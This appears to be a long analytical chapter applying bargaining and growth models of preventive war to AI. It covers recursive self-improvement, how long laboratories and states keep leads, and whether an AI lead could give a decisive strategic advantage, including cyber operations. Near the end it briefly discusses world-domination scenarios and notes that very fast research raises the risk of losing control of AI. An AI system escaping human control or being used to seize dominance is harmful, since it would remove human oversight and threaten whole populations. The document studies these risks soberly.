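The constant c cancels out, so any positive s moves x towards 1 and narrows the proportional gap, however fast the two countries grow. With s at 0.1, B's shortfall falls from 10 per cent of A's capability to about 3.7 per cent by time 10. B's delay behind A also shrinks. But with c at 1, the absolute gap still widens, because A's capability has grown so much that 3.7 per cent of it is more than 10 per cent of its starting level. The absolute gap shrinks only if s is greater than c.

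When φ is above 1, spillovers may not be enough for B to catch up. If φ is 2, the ratio of A's capability to B's falls only while s is greater than cB. With s at 2 and c at 1, the ratio falls until B's capability reaches 2, and then it starts to rise. To keep the ratio falling, B would need to learn from A faster and faster as both advanced.

A's government can influence s by keeping research secret, restricting exports or stopping foreign firms from buying its companies. But these measures may also cut A off from what B knows. Mastanduno notes that by the mid-1990s the United States was encouraging Japan to send it advanced technology with military uses, in recognition of what Japan had gained from American technology. If ideas flow both ways, restricting trade with B could reduce A's growth as well as B's.

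If both countries have the same c and φ, the equation lets B approach A but never pass it. In practice, B may overtake A by investing more, or by having better universities or fewer wars. If B's economy grows at 2.5 per cent a year and A's at 2 per cent, an 11 per cent lead for A disappears after about 22 years, even without any spillover. B may also overtake A by switching to a new technology in which A's experience counts for little, as American companies did in television.

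### Why φ above 1 cannot last

When φ is 2 and A starts at 1, the solution gives A infinite capability at time 1. No real economy, army or laboratory can reach infinite capability, so φ cannot stay above 1 indefinitely. Land, energy, skilled people or time for experiments eventually becomes scarce, and further capability then adds less to growth.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind, with φ close to 2, to estimates of the world's population over about two thousand years. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The equation required the population's growth rate to keep rising, but the rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. The population did not drop below the curve until the 1990s. Anyone who estimates that φ is above 1 in some activity, including AI research, therefore also needs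 to estimate how long it will stay there.

Suppose φ is 2 until a country's capability reaches 100, and its growth then stops. If one unit of time is ten years, A reaches the limit after 9.9 years, with 12 times B's capability. B reaches it about 13 months later, and the two are then equal. If A needs two years to turn its new capability into warships, B will have caught up before the first one is ready.

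## Bargaining over things that change future power

Suppose B demands a poor border province from A. If losing it makes further losses likely, as in the earlier series of disputed provinces, A may have reason to fight for it. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, examined whether two states in this position can still avoid war.

In his model, the two states share a territory. In each round B proposes a new division, and A either accepts it or goes to war. War is destructive and eliminates one of the two. B's chance of winning depends on how much land it held in the previous round, because it needs time to make military use of new land. A round therefore lasts about as long as B needs to do this.

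If the territory is worth 1 a round and δ is 0.9, holding all of it forever is worth 10. Suppose each state starts with half the land, B's chance of winning equals its share, and a war would cost A 1. If A fights at once, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1, or 4. Now suppose B demands another 1 per cent of the territory. A can accept this for a round, which gives it 0.49, and fight in the next. Fighting will then be worth 0.49 × 10 − 1, or 3.9, which is worth 3.51 today. The total is again 4, so A gains nothing by going to war now.

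B can do this every round, and after 50 rounds A has no land left. Diplomats call such gradual demands salami tactics. A's fear of future losses makes it resist large demands but does not protect it from a long series of small ones. If land added nothing to B's strength, B could take 10 per cent at once but would then stop.

Where B stops depends on how strongly land affects its chance of winning a war. If another 10 per cent of the land raises that chance by only 5 percentage points, B stops when it has 70 per cent. By then A could expect 3 from a war, the same as the value of keeping its remaining 30 per cent forever. If another 10 per cent raises B's chance by 20 points, land is highly cumulative in Van Evera's sense, but the two states still never fight, and B's demands grow each round until A disappears.

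Fearon proved that this game has no war if neither state prefers a gamble to a certain outcome of the same average value, B can make its demands as small as it likes, and B's chance of winning rises smoothly with its land. He also assumed that both states know the odds and have the same δ. His main theorem, about where the divisions end up, allows almost any rules of bargaining. But it covers only agreements that are already peaceful and keep moving in one direction, and it requires each state to prefer war to some possible division. It does not prove that other rules of bargaining would prevent war.

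### When one step is too large

Suppose B holds 40 per cent of land worth 10 in total. It would win a war with probability 0.6, and a war would cost each side 1. B expects 5 from fighting but its present land is worth only 4, so it will fight unless it gets more. All the land it could gain lies across a river, and a foothold on the far bank would raise its chance of winning to 0.8.

A can expect 3 from fighting now. If it gives up even a narrow strip, it keeps at most 0.6 this round and can expect only 1 from fighting in the next, worth 0.9 today. Giving up the strip is therefore worth at most 1.5, so A fights. Yet both would be better off if B took 55 per cent of the land and stopped there, which would give B 5.5 and A 4.5. B cannot credibly promise to stop, because once it is across the river it can get more. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides prefer some agreement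 to war, but at least one would later have reason to break it.

Czechoslovakia faced a similar choice in 1938, when Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, which contained much of the country's border fortifications. Britain and France pressed the Czechoslovak government to give it up. The government agreed, and German troops occupied Prague less than six months later.

A war can also start because the two sides can't divide what they want. If land changes hands only in whole provinces, each transfer shifts the odds of winning a war by a fixed amount, and a patient A may prefer to fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that the underlying problem is still commitment. Two states that both want one island could draw lots for it, with A's chance of getting it equal to its chance of winning a war. Both would avoid the damage of a war, but nothing would stop the loser from fighting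 anyway.

Powell also questioned how small a jump in power can cause a war. In Fearon's model, any jump is enough if the states are sufficiently patient, because war causes a one-time loss, which is small compared with what is at stake over an endless future. Powell thought it more natural to assume that war permanently destroys part of what the states are fighting over. If war destroys 20 per cent, and the state giving up land can dictate the terms, only a jump of at least 25 points is sure to cause war. If the state demanding land dictates the terms, a small jump can still cause one.

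### How fast is too fast

A may lose power without conceding anything if B's economy grows faster. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 a round, δ is 0.9, and A would win a war now with probability 0.6. War would again reduce each side's payoff by 1, so A can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 5, from fighting at once.

If A keeps the peace, its chance of winning will fall once, by s, before the next round. B cannot bind itself to be generous after that, so suppose it then concedes only what A could get by fighting, which is 5 − 10s. The most B can offer in the present round is the whole prize. Peace is therefore worth at most

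1 + 0.9(5 − 10s) = 5.5 − 9s.

A fights if peace is worth less than 5, which happens when s exceeds about 0.056. A fall of 10 points, for example, would leave peace worth at most 4.6.

The result depends heavily on how B behaves once it is stronger. In this example the prize is worth 10, but A expects only 5 from war and B only 3, so war wastes 2. If A could dictate terms after the shift, and so keep everything that peace saves, it would fight only when s exceeded about 0.256.

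Powell's general condition for war gives the same higher figure. Let W_A and W_B be what each side can expect from fighting now, W_B′ what B could expect in the next round, and V the total value of the prize. The two states are sure to fight if

δW_B′ − W_B > V − W_A − W_B.

The left side is the growth in B's power, and the right side is what war would waste. If the fall is more than 25.6 points, no division of the savings can prevent war. If it is between 5.6 and 25.6 points, A's decision depends on how much A expects B to leave it later.

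Speed matters as well as size. If B always concedes only what A could get by fighting, the same example gives these results:

| Fall in A's chance of winning | Result |
|---|---|
| **20 points in one round** | War at once |
| **5 points a round for four rounds** | Peace |
| **1 point, then 2, 4 and 8** | Peace for three rounds, then war |

A compounding gain can produce the last pattern, especially if growth accelerates, as it does when φ is above 1. A and B can still agree while the gain has little effect on the odds. The agreement is in danger once power begins to shift faster than B can compensate A, and A has most reason to fight just before that happens. An agreement may therefore work for years and then collapse, even if neither government has broken its word or changed its aims.

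The same reasoning applies to surprise attacks. Suppose attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If A waits and B strikes first, A's chance falls from 10 points above its usual level to 10 points below. Powell treats this as another rapid shift in power, although neither side has grown.

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested the effect of such shifts in power in a laboratory game with two rounds of bargaining. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller, as the theory predicts. But governments face far higher stakes, and they have to estimate the odds, which an experimenter can tell players.

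### Giving up power to keep the peace

In the example so far, A's chance of winning has fallen whatever the two states agreed, but B may be able to slow its own rise. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) modeled states that can trade military capabilities as well as territory, and found that they never fight if they can divide both freely. B could scrap enough warships to keep the fall in A's chance below 5.6 points. A would not have to trust B's promises about how it would use the ships, because B would no longer have them.

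Chadefaux gives several examples of such restraint. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two thirds the size of Britain's, partly to avoid provoking a preventive attack. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies when American shipbuilding threatened to overtake Britain's. Under the treaty they destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones, many of them American.

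Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which expired two years later. A state that has scrapped ships can build new ones if it still has shipyards, perhaps faster than its rivals can.

Some kinds of power are also hard to trade. B can't give up half of its first nuclear weapon or hand over its officers' experience. Economic growth is even harder to trade, because the income that makes B powerful also makes its citizens better off. Chadefaux suggests that China might not slow its growth just to reassure its neighbours.

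Supervision may offer a way around this problem. The European Coal and Steel Community, created by a 1951 treaty, placed the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority. West Germany could grow richer while its neighbours watched for signs that it was preparing for war. Allied troops also remained in West Germany, so it is hard to say how much the arrangement itself reassured France.

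Chadefaux found that Fearon's peaceful result can also fail when the rising state, B, is less patient than the declining state, A. A wants generous terms now to make up for poor terms later. B can grant them if it cares about the years when it will be strong, but a government that cares mainly about the present may refuse.

### Japan in 1941

Van Evera uses the word "window" for a period in which a state's relative power is falling or about to fall. During a window, the declining state may start a preventive war to avoid fighting later on worse terms. It also has less reason to negotiate, because the rising state may break any agreement once it is stronger. Japan in 1941 is one of his main cases.

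In July 1940 the American Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70 per cent, and the embargo of 1941 forced Japan to draw on its oil reserves. On 3 September 1941 Admiral Osami Nagano, the naval chief of staff, said Japan still had a chance to win a war, but warned that "we are getting weaker" while "the enemy is getting stronger". According to Van Evera, this reasoning dominated Japanese leaders' arguments for war.

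A settlement would have had to restore Japan's oil supply. But Japan would still have depended on American oil, and Washington could have stopped the sales again when its new ships were ready. Van Evera reports that Japan's leaders doubted the value of an agreement because they expected the United States to break it once Japan's relative power had declined. They also meant to treat an American refusal of their terms as proof that Washington wanted to force Japan into submission.

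This is good evidence that a commitment problem made agreement harder, but it doesn't show that the two countries would have agreed without one. Washington wanted Japanese troops out of China, and Japan's leaders wanted to keep much of what they had conquered. Japan had also caused part of its own decline, since the United States imposed the embargo in response to Japanese expansion.

In the worked example, A knows both its present chance of winning and how far that chance will fall. Van Evera thinks real governments often exaggerate windows, just as they exaggerate cumulativity, and that this mistake has caused wars. Japan's leaders were right to expect the United States to grow stronger, but overestimated what they could achieve by attacking first.

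### Why declining states often do not attack

Van Evera found preventive motives in most of the wars he surveyed, and he quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But this evidence covers only wars, so it leaves out declining states that stayed at peace. Britain did not attack the United States when American industry overtook its own, and in 1988 the Soviet Union responded to its economic difficulties by announcing a cut of 500,000 troops.

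Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large and rapid economic shifts as "exceedingly rare". If A's chance of winning falls by only 1 percentage point a round, B can easily compensate A. They also cite A. F. K. Organski's observation that the weaker side started almost all the major wars of recent history. This counts against the idea that dominant powers usually attack to stop others from catching up. It is weaker evidence against preventive war in general, because the weaker state may also be in decline, as Japan was.

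A very costly war may not be worth fighting, no matter how fast a state is declining. In the worked example, if war would cost A 5 instead of 1, A could expect only 1 from fighting, which B could match by letting A have the whole prize for a single round. Nuclear weapons can raise the cost of war far above this level.

The United States considered the problem before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the country to war or to dictatorship. The United States kept paying for deterrence, but Powell uses the letter to illustrate that even a state whose power isn't falling may attack if it expects a war to cost less than staying armed forever.

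An attacker may also turn other countries against itself. Van Evera argues that this political damage usually cancels the military benefit of surprise, and that the attack on Pearl Harbor made Americans much more willing to fight. And a forecast of decline may be wrong, as American fears of Japan in the 1980s turned out to be.

A declining state can also try to recover by investing more, finding allies, restricting exports or sabotaging its rival's projects, including those in AI. But a measure that slows a rival's rise may leave the rival facing a decline of its own, as the oil embargo did for Japan.

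## Would a small lead in AI research grow by itself?

When φ is above 1 in the growth equation, a leader's proportional lead over its rival grows even if the leader doesn't conquer or trade with anyone. AI research might work this way, because AI systems can do some of the work of building better AI systems, which may then do that work better. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement.

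Suppose A's best laboratory is a few months ahead of B's. The argument that this small lead could decide the whole contest has five premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up feeds on itself strongly enough to keep research accelerating.
3. The gains stay with the leader.
4. The leader turns its new capability into power before its rivals respond.
5. The rivals cannot stop it.

The conclusion depends on all five being true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance of all five would be about 33 per cent. Whether A could turn better AI into power, and whether B could prevent that, depends on many things besides AI research. But there is now some evidence on how much AI speeds up research, whether that speed-up sustains itself and how long leads last.

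### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how work changed at the company, which makes the Claude models. Until 2023 its staff wrote code themselves. Early chatbots then supplied snippets, and in 2025 the company moved to coding agents, AI systems that can write and edit whole files.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects the laboratories' own figures. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80 per cent of approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development that Claude led, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make these ratings.

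Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26 per cent of a project instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the project would go only about 35 per cent faster. The true effect could be larger, because AI may also help with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check its output.

Spending is even weaker evidence, because it measures research inputs rather than results. In a chart from OpenAI, reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The researchers evidently find the agents useful, but they could be spending this much on work that makes little difference to the next model.

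Estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic staff surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview put their own productivity gain at about four times. A wider survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The survey figures are self-reported, and an influential 2025 experiment found that AI made software engineers less productive. The models have improved since, but the experiment is a reason to distrust self-reported gains.

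Direct tests of research ability also give mixed results. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next with Claude's. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave six models the harder task of speeding up the training of a small language model, starting from a March 2026 version that was already highly optimised. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

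*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that help with an apple harvest. If the robots can reach only the low branches, they pick a lot of apples on the first day, but people still have to climb the tree for the rest. A laboratory that judged its agents by their early contribution would likewise expect far too much from them later.

People outside the companies can check little of this for themselves. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026), Conitzer judged the direct evidence for recursive self-improvement thinner than the evidence that AI threatens computer security. After a single request from him, a public AI system trained a language model from scratch. It then found some improvements, but the new model was far weaker than the one that built it.

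AI therefore speeds up parts of AI research, and its contribution is growing quickly. It is much less clear how much sooner the next model arrives as a result.

### What φ above 1 would mean for software

One measure of progress in AI software is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a laboratory needs less computing to reach the same performance. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match its performance by a factor of 700.

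Suppose efficiency follows the earlier growth equation, in which the rate of increase is proportional to the present level raised to the power φ. Two parameters then determine φ. The first, β, measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year, so percentage growth falls. The second, λ, measures how much a laboratory speeds up progress by adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast.

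If people do all the research, better software does not create more researchers, so φ is 1 − β. But if AI does all of it, doubling efficiency allows the same chips to run twice as many AI researchers. This adds λ:

φ = 1 + λ − β.

φ is then above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Research accelerates if the growing AI workforce outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Chan and colleagues take their values from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on three fields of AI research, where λ averaged 1.40 and β averaged 1.01. These values give a φ of about zero with human researchers and 1.39 with full automation. Efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. At a φ of 1.39, each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before, so the fifth would take about 1.5 months. After 17 months, research would be moving ten times as fast as today.

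The historical data support this only loosely. Central estimates of λ/β ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three fields the 90 per cent range extended below 1, where progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research labour by counting authors on published papers. The laboratories were also buying many more chips in these years, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from bigger computers. But most such estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true ratio could be higher.

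A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them will duplicate each other's work. Ord (2026) treats λ as at most 1 in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* because of this duplication. If λ is 1 and its ratio to β stays the same, φ falls to about 1.28 and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17, which gives rivals about six more months to respond.

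Forethought, a research organisation, has published some of the main work on this question. In a 2025 Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether automating AI research would cause such an explosion in software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson found that software progress had not historically met the condition for accelerating without further feedback. Davidson and three economists later modelled the automation of both software and hardware research, and found that fast enough automation could in principle produce explosive growth even though some tasks remained hard to automate.

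### Is the loop strong enough today?

A φ of 1.39 assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the present mixture of people and AI already meets the condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would speed up even if the laboratories added no more people or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

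- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The effect is 6.5, meaning that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
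- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index.

With the first two quantities at 1 and 6.5, each additional point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent for acceleration to continue. To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent. By this calculation, the feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration.

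They call the result rough, and modest changes to the inputs can reverse it:

| | Research gain per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Original calculation** | 9% | 15% |
| **Productivity only doubled** | 4% | 15% |
| **Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold** | 9% | 7% |
| **Most of the productivity gain came in the last six points** | 18% | 15% |

The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's survey of its staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also covers only human work, and research depends on chips as well, so the true gain is probably below 9 per cent. The tenfold growth in efficiency is a 2026 estimate by Ho that covers every stage of training. It lowers the required gain to 7 per cent, but the requirement rises again if research effort is also growing faster than before.

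The last row uses invented figures. Suppose productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points and to 4 times that original level over the last six. The average gain is still 9 per cent a point, but the gain over the last six is 18 per cent a point, enough to sustain acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so their average may understate the current gain.

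In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. The calculation is good evidence that AI research is not already accelerating by itself, but it is a poor basis for predicting what will happen in 2027.

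### Chips, experiments and data

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 2 million to 200 million people if AI matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems. But researchers also need chips for their experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would soon have to wait for one another's experiments to finish.

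How serious this is depends on how large the experiments have to be. A 2025 paper by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and final training by the same proportion. But researchers can sometimes use very small models to predict how a large one will behave, and Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data how far AI researchers can replace experiments.

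Some algorithms are also of little use without more chips. The transformer, the design behind most language models, greatly improves large models but does much less for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues show that if all progress were like this, AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms and yet be unable to make better models until someone built larger computers.

Progress can also stall when AI is good at improving only part of the process. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half the computing. If AI made one step a thousand times more efficient, training would still need just over half as much computing as before. A laboratory would progress rapidly only until the improved step needed almost no computing.

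Data may be a tighter limit in some subjects than others. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. But in mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own attempts and learn from those that succeed. AI research shares some of this advantage, since an agent can change a training program and see whether it runs faster. In biology, testing an idea may require an experiment that takes weeks. AI could therefore become much better at AI research long before it became much better at designing weapons or running an economy.

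### How long each cycle takes

Chips can also delay research more simply, because large training runs can take three months or more. Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long an improvement takes to lead to better research. The usual equation leaves out this delay because it treats improvement as continuous, and any φ above 1 then leads to infinite capability at a definite date. Ord shows that this can't happen if each cycle takes a fixed time, however much each cycle adds, because only a finite number of cycles fit before any date.

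He thinks the generation time will probably fall for a while and then reach a minimum. Suppose each cycle raises capability by 20 per cent. If the cycles shrink from six months to one month, annual growth rises from 44 per cent to about 790 per cent. If they cannot get any shorter, growth stays at that rate, and φ in the equation has returned to 1. A's proportional lead over B would widen while its cycles were shrinking faster than B's, and stop widening once both reached the same minimum.

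Burtsev's model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes a delay. He divides the extra research productivity from an improvement by the rate at which further improvement becomes harder. If this ratio is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. In his basic model, adding staff or chips speeds up progress but does not change the ratio, so rapid progress alone does not show that the ratio has risen above 1.

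Burtsev illustrates the model by calculating how long it takes to get from broadly capable AI to AI that is far better:

| Strength of feedback | Years between the two levels |
|---|---|
| **0** | 72 |
| **0.5** | 53 |
| **3** | 12 |
| **6** | 2.7 |
| **15** | 0.45 |

These results are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the two levels himself. For the case without feedback, he based the timing on surveys in which experts expected AI of this kind around 2050. He also chose the strengths of feedback to produce different outcomes, and says that no direct estimates constrain them. But the model shows that the strength of feedback, which nobody has measured, can change the answer from decades to months. In every case the feedback eventually weakens as the remaining improvements become harder to find.

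### Does the leader keep its gains?

Even if AI research accelerates, the leader's advantage may not grow, because laboratories hire from one another, read the same papers and use much of the same software. A company may even sell its best model to a rival, whose staff use it for their own research.

Burtsev's equations can show how such spillovers affect a lead. Suppose A and B have identical laboratories, except that A has just made an extra improvement. Let a laboratory's own feedback be what its improvements add to its later research, and the transfer be what they add to the other's. In both cases 1 is just enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. Their combined progress feeds on itself if own feedback plus transfer is above 1, but the gap between them grows only if own feedback minus transfer is above 1:

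| Own feedback | Transfer | Sum | Difference | Combined progress | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.7** | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | Feeds on itself | Shrinks |
| **1.0** | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | Feeds on itself | Shrinks slowly |
| **1.2** | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | Feeds on itself | Grows |

In the first two cases, AI research as a whole accelerates while A loses its lead. So evidence that the feedback can sustain acceleration does not show that it can make a small lead grow. Burtsev's scenarios, whose parameters are also illustrative, show a similar pattern. Research moves between his two levels of AI in 2.8 years when laboratories share a great deal. It takes 6.1 years when they share little, yet that is when the gaps between them widen.

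So far, leads have been short. OpenAI had the strongest public model for about a year after it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in March 2025. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model that anyone could download, and a paper explaining its training method.

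Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the capabilities index, offers a more general estimate. Chan and colleagues cite its finding from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this is also a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China. If a Chinese company made the best open model, China would be at most four months behind on the same measure, and possibly less, because it might also have a better closed model.

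But comparisons of released models can miss a lead in research, which matters most. Laboratories use new systems in their own research before selling them, and a company that expects the feedback to be strong has reason to wait longer. If A's laboratory uses a model for six months before releasing it, and B matches that model four months after the release, B is ten months behind in research.

Past leads are also a limited guide because AI did little of the research when OpenAI lost its lead in 2024. Automation could reduce spillovers, since AI systems don't take what they know to a competitor by changing jobs, as human researchers do. But it could also make theft more valuable. Unlike the models of 2023, a model that can do research would give a thief a workforce as well as a product, if the thief had the chips to run it.

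### Why four months could come to matter more

Suppose B always reaches A's present level of efficiency four months later. With efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, A's software is 1.9 times as efficient as B's. If progress speeds up and the lag stays the same, the ratio grows:

| Pace of research | Time for efficiency to double | A's efficiency compared with B's | Lag that would keep the ratio at 1.9 |
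|---|---|---|---|
| **Today's** | 4.5 months | 1.9 times | 4 months |
| **Three times as fast** | 1.5 months | 6.3 times | 40 days |
| **Ten times as fast** | 2 weeks | About 470 times | 12 days |

At ten times today's pace, AI research would make as much progress in four months as it now makes in 40. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. The gap can widen even if the rival is just as good at research as the leader and falls no further behind in time.

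The bottom row depends on B staying four months behind. If B learns mostly by copying A's products, faster AI might also help it copy them sooner. But some delays, such as the time B spends waiting for A to release a model or training its own, may not shrink in proportion. The lag could also grow if A stopped releasing its best models.

A's advantage also lasts only while progress continues. If A's software reaches a limit and stops improving, B will reach the same limit four months later and catch up, as the follower did in the earlier example of growth that stops at a ceiling.

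### Leads between firms and leads between states

If Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, the leading company changes, but the United States is no further ahead of China. Frequent changes in which company leads are therefore weak evidence that a country's lead is fragile. They may even be a sign that the country has several laboratories capable of keeping its lead.

Having several laboratories also gives a rival more places to learn from. Suppose A has three laboratories, and the second and third are one and two months behind the best. If B can steal only from the third and needs three months to use what it takes, B will be five months behind A's best laboratory. Stealing from the best laboratory instead would leave B just as far behind if better security there added two months to the delay.

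Spillovers may also be much weaker between countries than between companies in the same city. When an engineer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, she takes useful knowledge with her, but that knowledge stays in the United States. In the two-laboratory example, the transfer might be 0.4 between American companies but only 0.1 from them to China. A company's lead over its neighbour could then shrink while its country's lead over a rival shrank more slowly or grew.

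Governments do not automatically share in their companies' lead either. A laboratory may have a model that its country's armed forces have never used, and a government that wants such a model has to buy it, order the company to hand it over or build its own.

A lag in months also leaves out how many copies of a model each country can run. If A has five times as many chips as B, it can run five times as many AI researchers even when both have the same model.

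## Could a lead in AI be turned into dominance?

A growing lead in AI research harms B only if A can use it. The last two premises of the argument are that A turns its lead into power before B responds, and that B can't stop it. If both are true, A has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an advantage, in technology or anything else, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

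This is a higher standard than winning a war. In 2003 the United States took Baghdad in about three weeks, then fought insurgents in Iraq for years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of success, of which only the second meets Bostrom's definition. With "subnuclear dominance", A could subdue B in most disputes but would still have to fear B's nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", A could overcome those weapons too.

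Many people in the AI industry expect the leader in AI to become dominant. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect automated research to give the leader superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect the leader to use it to develop new weapons, then use or threaten to use those weapons to shut down every other AI programme. The paper collects what experts had written and does not test whether their claims are true.

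In the earlier two-laboratory example, a lead in automated research grew only when spillovers were small, but supporters of the doctrine think any such lead will grow. They also assume that A will keep control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that very fast research makes a loss of control more likely, in which case no state would dominate.

### The Gulf War and the American nuclear monopoly

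Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes one of the strongest cases for the doctrine in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in a 100-hour ground war, even though Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the coalition's victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive.

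If a century of progress in military technology takes ten years, a three-year lead equals 30 years of progress at the usual rate, but a four-month lead equals only about three. For four months to equal 20 years, progress would have to be 60 times as fast as usual, rather than ten. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough if AI improved very suddenly, though he admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress.

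Besides having better designs, the coalition had spent years building its weapons and training people to use them, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Stephen Biddle, a military analyst, argued in 1996 that the coalition's technology was so effective partly because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly.

A closer precedent is the period from 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first, and its government did not want another war. This suggests a monopoly on a powerful new weapon isn't enough for dominance if its owner has few copies or won't use them. However, atomic bombs couldn't help design better weapons or run factories, so the comparison may understate what superintelligence could do.

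### Cyber operations

A cyberattack would probably be the fastest way to use a lead in AI, because A wouldn't have to build a factory first. A would need software that finds flaws in B's computer systems, hidden access to each target, and a way to disable many of them at once. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a weapon could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Operators of power grids and water systems sometimes leave known flaws unfixed for years, because they can't interrupt the service or the software's maker has gone out of business. An attacker could also burn out large transformers, which can take years to replace.

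B could search its own systems with AI only a few months behind A's, disconnect the most important ones and prepare to run others by hand. It would still have an army. A would therefore have to invade, or frighten B into surrendering, before B recovered. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars involving the leading cyber powers. That record reflects what human hackers could do, so it's weak evidence about AI that can attack thousands of systems at once. But it suggests that breaking into a system is much easier than doing lasting military harm.

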